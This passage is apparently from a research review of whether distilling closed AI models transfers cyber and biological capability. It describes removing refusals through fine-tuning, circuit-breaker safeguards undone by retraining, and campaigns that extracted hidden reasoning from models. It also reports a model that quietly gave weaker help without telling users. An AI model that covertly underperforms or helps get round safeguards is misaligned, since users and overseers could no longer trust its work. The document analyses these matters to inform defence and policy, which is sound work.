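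A plausible explanation for the reversal is that a student trained on long traces tends to reason at length and may use up a small budget before it finishes. A student trained on summaries may reason more briefly, which helps most when tokens are scarce. As the budget grew from 16,000 to 520,000 tokens, the trace-trained student's ExploitBench score rose from 13.6% to 36.0%, while the summary-trained student's rose only from 18.0% to 26.2%. A determined attacker with a valuable target would probably pay for the larger budget, so the results at the maximum budget are more worrying.

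Reinforcement learning made a bigger difference than the traces did. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the score of the student trained on visible material from 1.5% to 30.6%, more than twice what the trace-trained student scored without it. On ExploitBench, the student trained on visible material scored 26.2% with reinforcement learning, compared with 20.3% for the trace-trained student without it. So an adversary who never sees a trace but can run some reinforcement learning may get better results than one who has the traces but only does supervised fine-tuning. The jump from 1.5% after only light training also suggests that the student already had much of the skill but was failing to use it.

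OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning traces can limit the transfer of cyber capability. The results support this for students with large budgets, but the limit is modest. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on visible material scored 73% as high on ExploitBench as the student trained with reasoning traces, and 80% as high on SEC-bench Pro. OpenAI has since made its traces much harder to extract. The company has a commercial interest in the subject and is campaigning for laws against unauthorised distillation. It plans to repeat the work with other students and training procedures.

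### The comparison with no teacher

OpenAI calls the student trained on visible material its baseline. This is the right baseline for measuring what traces add, but it cannot show how much skill came from the teacher in total. Measuring that would require the same student's scores without any of the teacher's data, before and after the same reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞 gives scores only for the two distilled students.

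Two invented baselines show how much depends on what the student would have scored after reinforcement learning alone. If it would have reached 25% on ExploitBench, the teacher's visible outputs added about one percentage point, and hiding the traces prevented nearly all of the possible transfer. If it would have reached only 5%, the visible outputs added about 21 points, and access to the traces would have added another 10. The published scores, 26.2% with visible outputs and 36.0% with traces, are compatible with both cases. A developer ought to respond to the two cases differently, because hiding the traces is an effective defence in the first but leaves most of the transfer in place in the second.

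The study doesn't measure the effect of refusals either. As in the chemistry experiment, measuring it would require a third student, trained on offensive work from a version of the teacher that doesn't refuse it.

Developers already have models that could serve as such a teacher. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*, OpenAI tested its models on requests that involved chaining several exploits, bypassing logins and gaining higher privileges on a system. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and reserves for approved security specialists, completed 95%. The difference may partly reflect greater skill, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber specifically for security work, but much of it presumably reflects fewer refusals. A general model can thus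 withhold nearly all advanced offensive work while remaining useful for programming. How much a student model loses as a result is still unknown.

### Where better reasoning runs out of facts

Medicine is a useful test of the limits of reasoning because medical exam questions usually require both a chain of inference and specific facts about drugs or diseases. In medicine, researchers have also tried the methods that worked so well in mathematics.

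One such attempt, a 2025 project by Huang and colleagues called m1, closely followed the design of s1. They trained Qwen2.5 models on up to 23,000 medical questions with reasoning traces. The students improved, and the smaller ones outperformed earlier medical models of similar size. But reasoning beyond about 4,000 tokens brought no further benefit and could lower performance. The researchers also made the models keep reasoning when the models would have stopped, a technique that had helped s1 solve two more competition problems. In medicine it did not reliably improve performance, and sometimes a model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

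Huang and colleagues examined individual cases and identified missing medical knowledge as a main obstacle. If a model has false information about a drug, further reasoning builds on the mistake. A mathematician can often find an error by reworking the problem, but nothing in a patient's description will show that a remembered dose is wrong. More and better training data helped, as did larger models, and both give a student model more facts.

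*Knowledge or Reasoning?*, a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, tried to measure knowledge and reasoning separately. The researchers split each model's written reasoning into steps, with one score for whether the facts in the steps were correct and another for how much each step reduced the model's uncertainty about the final answer. They compared ordinary Qwen models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, and trained both further on medical and mathematical questions.

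The R1 students' reasoning ability did not transfer well to medicine, even after the additional training. This is probably the clearest published example of a reasoning gain that fails to make up for missing facts. However, DeepSeek built its smaller Qwen students on a version specialised for mathematics, which may have known less medicine from the start. Supervised fine-tuning on medical data raised accuracy, and the researchers consider it essential in medicine because it supplies knowledge. Yet fine-tuning often made the reasoning worse in both subjects. The average reasoning step reduced uncertainty 38.9% less than in the untrained models, so a student could answer more questions correctly even though its reasoning steps were less informative.

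Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also helped in medicine by leading models to drop inaccurate or irrelevant facts from their reasoning. A student model that has learned both the right fact and a wrong one can improve this way without new information, but this process cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

These findings match the chemistry experiment, where skill improved but knowledge of synthesis routes did not. The evidence from medicine is a limited guide to weapons, because exam questions cover well-documented facts, and a student's gaps in those are relatively easy to fill from public text. Some of the facts that matter for a biological weapon may be much harder to find.

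### Why cyber and biology may differ

A teacher's harmless work is likely to help a student more with cyberattacks than with biological weapons, for several reasons. The most obvious is that ordinary programming and cyberattacks require many of the same skills. Finding a flaw in a program requires reading code closely, tracing how data moves through it, and testing it with unexpected input. Programmers routinely do the same things to fix faults, and a closed model will readily help them. OpenAI acknowledges that the skill that lets a defender find a weakness also lets an attacker exploit it.

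The missing facts are also easier to obtain for software than for biology. A flaw in a program follows from its code, so a student that has the code has all the information it needs and lacks only the skill to find the flaw, which worked examples can improve. A model cannot work out how an organism behaves under particular conditions from anything it can inspect. Someone must have already measured and recorded that behavior, or the user has to run the experiment.

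Computers can also check much of the work automatically. They can often find out quickly whether an exploit works against a test system. This makes reinforcement learning practical, which may be why a light round of it had such a large effect in OpenAI's study. Automatic checking also lets a mediocre student succeed by making many attempts. A student with an independent 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50. Real attempts are less independent, because a student often repeats the same mistake, but an attacker who can check each result easily loses little by trying again.

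Biology rarely offers such a check. A laboratory experiment can take days or weeks, it costs money, and it may fail for reasons that aren't in the written procedure. Experienced researchers know from practice what a healthy culture looks like or when a step has gone slightly wrong, and they never write much of this down. A student could be trained with another model as the judge instead of an experiment, but a judge as unreliable as the best one in the chemistry study would reward many procedures that only sound right.

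The contrast has exceptions. Some biological work, such as analysing genetic sequences, happens entirely on a computer and resembles programming. Attackers sometimes need facts that no model can work out by reasoning, such as how a company has configured its private network, though they can often find these by probing the system.

This suggests that refusals protect less in cybersecurity than in biology, where the student model may be unable to work out or test a withheld fact. But no published study appears to have run the same distillation experiment in both fields, so the size of the difference is a matter of judgement.

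## Experiments on adding openly available domain data

Many of the facts that a teacher model refuses to give are in the public literature. A student model's pre-training may have included the relevant papers, someone can train the student further on them, or it can look them up while it works.

### Models that never saw the papers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model gets from the biology literature by removing that literature from the training data and then putting it back. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents on subjects that could help someone make a biological weapon. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strictest filter removed every flagged document,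 about 8% of the main collection. Milder versions used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that looked harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. They left out the 32% of questions for which three other models could pick the right answer without seeing the question. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the most strictly filtered one 35.4%, while guessing would score 25%. In a harder version, the models had to rate each answer separately instead of comparing the four options. The unfiltered model then scored 36.3% and the filtered one 24.4%, which is no better than guessing. The harder version is probably the better measure of knowledge, because a model that sees all the options can use hints in their wording. Filtering lowered scores on a broad test of general knowledge by less than two points.

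The researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of material the filter had removed. They made two passes through 24,453 scientific papers, a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this training far better than models with safeguards added after pre-training. In earlier research, such safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

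Circuit breaking, one of those later safeguards, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of an unwanted subject. It quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the protected model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which taught it nothing about weapons. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores. The circuit-broken model evidently still had the knowledge, like the suppressed models in the Korean and arithmetic experiments, while the filtered models would have had to learn it.

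### The price of putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps isn't much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such run at about $50.

Their own experiment used models that learn patterns in protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. When the researchers left viral proteins out of the training data, their largest model, with 3 billion weights, was clearly worse at these predictions for viruses but not for other organisms. Further training on the missing sequences restored its performance and cost $47 to $79.

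Relearning to predict medical text took even less data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the pre-training data of a model with about a billion weights. The model then needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. That much text can hardly teach medicine, so much of the recovery was probably in vocabulary and style. Glarou and Jaggi also deliberately made the model worse at medical text at intervals during pre-training. This raised the requirement about twentyfold, to 2.1 million tokens, which is still a small amount of text.

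All of these estimates assume that the adversary already has the right text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting it to be the real obstacle. They note that the Proxy's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and suggest that good training data could require tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time. They also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into collecting such data relates to its effect on a model. The obstacle is surely smaller for material that anyone can download from a journal's website than for material that an expert has to write.

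### A student whose pre-training was not filtered

Someone who wants a capable student has no reason to start from a filtered model, and an ordinary open-weight model may already contain the published facts. The teacher's refusals could keep those facts out of the student only if the student's own developer had filtered out the same subjects. O'Brien and colleagues found that the developers who mention such filtering don't say precisely what they removed.

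The harmless answers that Kaunismaa and colleagues used amounted to only about 3% of the text that the filtered biology models resisted in the filtering experiment. The fields and tests differ, but this supports the view that the student models' gains in chemistry came mostly from knowledge they already had. The unsuccessful textbook baseline used nearly as little text, so it doesn't show that a much larger collection of research papers would also fail.

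A model can also use facts that appear in its prompt, even if it never learned them in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, but no defence or combination of defences withstood an adversary who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

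The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. In practice, someone has to find the right paper among thousands and notice when two papers disagree. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find a dangerous fact, a person could use the same tool to find it, so the model might add little. This is a fair point about single facts, but it is less convincing for a long project, where a student model with good general skills could save a novice a great deal of searching and sorting.

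### OpenAI's search for a worst case

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study of how an adversary might misuse it. The researchers assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first used reinforcement learning to bring refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, with little loss of ability. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking exercises with a command-line terminal.

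The biology version combined domain data with access to the public web, so it shows roughly what the best-equipped developers could get from open sources at the time. The researchers compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | What it measures | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
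|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on little-documented know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failures in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than the others |
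| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Mostly practical virology and molecular biology | About equal | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

Part of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing. On the long written answers, the released model scored zero because it declined every question, while the trained model scored above the researchers' approximate figure of 20% for human experts.

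Wallace and colleagues also looked at whether having less biology in pre-training had held gpt-oss back. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of other biology data in several collections. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The researchers infer that an adversary might not gain much quickly by adding biology text back. However, the comparison is weak because the two models differ in many ways, and the researchers also say that restoring the filtered documents might have raised the scores further.

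Training for cyberattacks barely improved the model's performance. The trained model did slightly better on professional-level hacking exercises, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. In simulated networks where a model had to chain several steps together, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from poor general habits, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach, rather than from a lack of public information. The model didn't try to use the browser in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

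One of the cyber tests used distillation. The researchers trained gpt-oss on successful solutions by a stronger model, a predecessor of o3, and saw no improvement, unlike the studies in which a better teacher made a better student. This is probably because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning of the kind that teaches such skills, and the extra training set was small. A student may gain much less from a teacher once its own developer has trained it well.

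OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little to the risk from existing open-weight models, and used this finding in its decision to release it. The company was judging its own product, but it compared its trained model with rivals that had received no such training, which would tend to make gpt-oss look more dangerous. The conclusion applied to the models of mid-2025. Stronger open-weight models have since appeared, so an adversary today would start from a better student, and o3 is no longer a sensible upper limit. Wallace and colleagues warned that if each release counts as safe because it is only slightly better than the last, the small increases could still add up to a dangerous level.

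### Facts that no document states

A fact missing from the literature may still follow from what the literature contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether training alone can lead a model to such a fact. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on data that implied a fact without stating it, then asked the models about that fact directly, without letting them reason in writing first.

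In one of the five tasks, the data gave distances between known cities and five hidden ones, with about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. The hidden cities were identified only by labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers slightly altered the distances so that the models could not match them to remembered ones. When asked which city a label stood for, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred to choose the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, giving the right one an average probability of 57%.

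The other tasks had mixed results:

- **Hidden ones and zeros.** The models saw only whether sums of several hidden values were odd or even. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%.
- **Biased coins.** The models saw single coin flips and had to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. They often answered wrongly, but the probabilities they gave were enough to identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.
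- **Arithmetic functions.** The models saw inputs and outputs. They could usually state a simple rule, such as adding 14, but struggled with more complicated ones.
- **Mixtures of two functions.** The data gave no name to either function. The models did better than chance at identifying the pair but poorly overall.

Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt worked less well than training on them, so the models probably inferred the hidden facts during training. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were tested on, which suggests that this ability may grow with scale.

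The researchers nevertheless thought that models of that time were unlikely to do this in settings that matter for safety. Their data had thousands of clean observations, all relevant to a few unknowns, whereas real papers offer only a few indirect clues about a withheld detail, mixed with much irrelevant material. But forbidding written reasoning made the task artificially hard, and a current reasoning model that finds the clues could work through them in writing.

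Later research has studied more kinds of inference, but the problems are not much more realistic. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines how a model uses facts from earlier training data to explain examples it meets later. It also cites work showing that models can describe behaviour they have been trained to display, even though the training examples never describe it. Neither result is evidence that a student model can reconstruct an unpublished laboratory method.

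### From written answers to laboratory work

All of these tests score text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether such text helps people do the work in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers.

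The participants worked alone on five tasks that simulated producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The main outcome was whether they completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) managed this. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's rate is held at 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate of under 2% to about 17% with AI. The trial is therefore compatible with AI seriously reducing a novice's chance of success, leaving it unchanged, or more than doubling it.

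The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is evidence against the very large effects that some people feared, at least for those models and users, but it cannot show that the models were useless.

Other results point to a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In a model that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than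 the planned analysis.

The trial is relevant to distillation because its participants had direct access to leading closed models. A student model trained on those models' answers would probably have helped a novice no more than the models themselves did. But the trial covers only mid-2025 models and people who had received four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case, since later models, better tools and more practised users could change the result. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some steps, which made the work easier than it would be in reality.

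### Where published text runs out

Public data can supply a student model with published facts, and often already has, but it helps less with unpublished details. To test models on such details, Wallace and colleagues asked biologists with doctorates to write down protocols they had used that were not available online. The biologists then described mistakes in carrying out the protocols, and the models had to explain what had gone wrong. Even after training on biology with a browser, gpt-oss was worse than the experts at debugging protocols. Without that training, gpt-oss had also beaten the other open-weight models on this test, so its lead owed little to the extra biology data.

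A closed teacher may also lack many of these details, since it learned largely from published text. Where it lacks them, its refusals withhold nothing from the student. But developers also pay experts to write private training data, and in those areas a teacher could have information that the student would not get elsewhere.

People also need to correct their errors, and they cannot learn from more text which of their own steps has failed. In the laboratory trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. An expert might have noticed the mistakes, but a novice had little to check them against. Few participants finished, even though they could try as often as they liked and could have the DNA they had made read within a day.

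That leaves tacit knowledge, the largely unwritten know-how that experienced researchers gain through practice. The trained gpt-oss did well on a test of such knowledge, but a model can choose the right answers without having the skill. Participants in both arms of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the work being done rather than only describing it.

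However, tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people often assume. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, although the researchers had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Far more people failed at assembling DNA and at producing the virus. Public material can evidently teach some bench skills, and a student model could direct a novice to it, but the novice still has to practise.

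## What extraction campaigns sought and what countermeasures achieved

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the questions for the teacher model. Companies that collect a rival's answers without permission choose their own questions, so accounts of their campaigns show what a well-funded developer wants from a closed model. Nearly all of these accounts come from the US government or the US developers whose models were targeted, and outsiders can check very little in them.

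### The campaigns

In the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and claims the three companies went through resellers. The table gives Anthropic's figures. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.

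| Accused company | Exchanges | What Anthropic believes it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, marking of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools |

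MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In the chemistry experiment, student models improved more with each newer teacher model, so a developer that switches this fast gets most of the benefit of every release.

In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba, alleging 28.8 million exchanges. In September, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Anthropic reported a slightly different practice, saying that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

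Other developers have reported smaller numbers. Google counted more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models in a single campaign, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI's main account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, describes a July attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The company saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, then found related activity across more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July but did not disclose how many of the requests succeeded.

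A White House memo in April also accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. In September the cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued a joint advisory that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* summarises the advisory. The agencies believe that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling the campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

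The advisory lists nearly the same targets as Anthropic. The agencies claim that DeepSeek wanted reasoning, writing, question answering and specialised work such as law, and that Moonshot wanted software engineering and mathematics. For the other companies they mention coding, customer service, reasoning and agents.

### Denials and the strength of the evidence

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, but this was two months before OpenAI published its accusation, so it wasn't a response to it. At the time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled the company's models. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander". Neither denial addresses the specific accounts and dates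 that the American companies describe.

Anthropic claims high confidence in its attributions. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, matched details of the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of the MiniMax campaign with that company's published product plans. These matches are fairly specific, but the February post does not include the underlying records, so readers have to trust Anthropic's description. OpenAI is more cautious. It attributes a core cluster of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot but is unsure whether all the operators belonged to the same group. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company gave no hard evidence for the link. By November OpenAI was also attributing some attempts to DeepSeek, according to OKDIARIO.

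The counts also depend on judgement. In testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee, Toner (2026) described the 16 million exchanges as ones that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". She added that the companies treated the activity as a breach of their terms of service. A heavy user with repetitive work might look like a distiller, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of the exchanges came from such users.

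All of the accusers have something to gain. The companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. It says the rapid progress of Chinese developers depends partly on American models and therefore doesn't show that the controls have failed. The government's concerns also go beyond safety. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House official behind the April memo, complained of both cheap imitations and the loss of the guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

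Companies outside China also use distillation. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes it as a standard industry technique and the use of closed services for it as a long-standing grey area. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and xAI turned out to have been distilling from OpenAI. In a commentary first published by the legal site Lawfare, Sokhansanj urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict models because of it.

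Even so, several rival companies have described similar campaigns by overlapping sets of firms, so it seems safe to accept that large-scale collection took place. The exact counts are less certain. How much of any Chinese model's ability came from this collection is even less certain, because the number of exchanges a company collected doesn't show what its student model learned from them.

### Why refusals had little to act on

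Almost everything on these lists is work that American developers sell. A request to analyse some data or repair a program is harmless, and a model that refused it would be useless to paying customers. Anthropic's example, a request for careful data analysis with the reasoning set out, "may seem benign on its own", as the company concedes. It was recognisable as part of an extraction campaign only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Refusal training acts on one request at a time, so it gave the model no reason to refuse.

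The requests for hidden reasoning are a partial exception, because developers now train models to refuse them, just as they train them to refuse requests about weapons. But these refusals protect the teacher model's reasoning on every subject, most of them harmless, and are not specific to hazardous knowledge.

None of these accounts appears to report anyone collecting answers about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The closest claim concerns cyber skills. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic in October cited Zhipu as a company that had extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models while developing GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, which carries a Reuters report of the same announcement, says only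 that Zhipu "attempted" to distil Claude's capabilities. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters. Neither report makes clear whether the company collected answers about attacks or about ordinary programming and defensive work.

If Zhipu obtained answers about attacks, Claude's safeguards failed. If it obtained only permitted work, the safeguards may have worked as designed while the student model learned skills an attacker could also use. OpenAI considers the second possibility realistic and ran its cyber experiment for that reason.

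The companies have reported no weapons-related campaigns, which is some evidence that they haven't seen one on a large scale. They would have a strong motive to publicise one, since it would support their case for legal restrictions better than copied programming does. Commercial developers also have little use for weapons-related material, because their customers pay for coding and agents.

A small collection could easily escape notice, though. The chemistry experiment used about 5,000 harmless answers, which is 0.03% of the 16 million exchanges in the campaigns that Anthropic describes. If one exchange in 3,000 had concerned organic chemistry, the collectors would have had enough chemistry answers for the experiment, and the subject would probably not have been listed as a target. DeepSeek's requests covered reasoning on "diverse tasks", which might well include science. Relayed customer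 requests would cover whatever the customers asked. According to Anthropic, one request that reached Claude through Moonshot was for an analysis of surveillance footage and had links to China's army.

Someone who wanted hazardous skills in particular could also collect far fewer answers and choose them more carefully. CNAS notes that a developer can target specific skills by choosing which questions to ask and how many. Defences built to detect millions of exchanges may miss a few thousand. The campaigns on record are good evidence of what AI companies want, but we can infer little from them about what a weapons programme would do.

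### What developers added

Since refusals could not stop this kind of collection, developers have added other defences. Most of them protect hidden reasoning, which is especially valuable for training a student model. The large services already returned only summaries or encrypted records of this reasoning, and they have now tied those records more closely to the account and conversation that produced them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the restrictions began with accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, where the company saw the most abuse, and cover every account on its two newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has made similar changes. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report, describes them as one of several defences, along with training the model to refuse requests for its reasoning and using classifiers to check requests and answers for leaks.

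Account screening relies on patterns of use instead of content. The joint advisory lists signs such as round-the-clock activity without human pauses, new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum usage, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types it found distillers exploited most often. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable, and the pace rose sharply over the summer.

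A more aggressive defence is to make the answers worse. The advisory recommends that developers vary their responses to suspected distillers, limit the depth of reasoning, reach correct information by different routes, or write in an inconsistent style. They can also switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them, and alter the answers once they have confirmed a malicious campaign. Another suggestion is differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs and can make them less accurate for everyone.

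These measures would probably differ widely in their effect on a student model. Changing the style of answers may do little to stop a student from learning chemistry, because a correct procedure in an odd style is still correct. Passing suspects to a weaker model looks more promising, since the teacher's strength mattered so much in the chemistry experiment. Wrong answers would do the most harm, both to the student and to any honest customer the developer had wrongly suspected.

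Hiding a safeguard creates its own problems, as Anthropic found in June. When its Claude Fable 5 model recognised requests about building advanced language models, it deliberately gave less effective help without telling the user. The restriction targeted AI development in general, not distillation specifically. After an outcry, the company apologised and promised to show users when a weaker model, Opus 4.8, had taken over. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, whereas the company could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner.

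Hidden changes can also mislead the people who test models for danger. If a classifier wrongly flags a safety researcher's account, the researcher might test the weaker substitute and report that the original model is safer than it is. The advisory addresses this by recommending that developers tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour.

Finally, the advisory urges developers and cloud companies to share clues such as internet addresses and timing patterns, because a campaign spread across several services may look small on each one. OpenAI passed what it learned in July to the Frontier Model Forum and to government channels.

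### Reported results

Both companies report large improvements. Anthropic announced on 12 October that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of a campaign.

On 20 November, OpenAI published results from an internal test in which automated attackers, driven by six models, adapted their attempts to the target model's responses. The table compares GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

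| What the attackers tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Anthropic's figure comes from real traffic, so it reflects what distillers actually did, but a company can count only the extraction it detects. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that nobody has independently audited the result and that it covers only Anthropic's own platform, so some distillers may have moved to another provider. OpenAI's test uses automated attackers, so the testers know about every attempt, but the result depends on how well those attackers imitate real ones.

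A low success rate can still yield many reasoning traces if a campaign is large enough. Suppose OpenAI's rates applied to 16,000 separate requests, the number it saw on the two busiest days in July. About 8,600 of the earlier requests would have exposed the model's reasoning under the older safeguards, compared with 32 under the newer ones. For current requests, the figures would be about 3,700 and 144. The s1 project improved a student model's mathematics with 1,000 traces, and a campaign seven times as large could collect that many from current requests under the newer safeguards unless OpenAI closed the accounts first. Account screening and protection of the reasoning therefore work better together than either would alone.

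Neither company has claimed to know how long the improvement will last, and Anthropic says it cannot tell how long its defences will withstand new techniques.

The greater limitation of these figures for judging the transfer of hazardous skill is that they all concern hidden reasoning. They don't measure how many ordinary answers distillers still collect, or how capable a student model becomes by training on them. The students in the chemistry experiment, and one of the two in OpenAI's cyber experiment, improved without the teacher's exact reasoning, so a defence that stopped all extraction of reasoning could have almost no effect on them.

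### What blocking costs ordinary users

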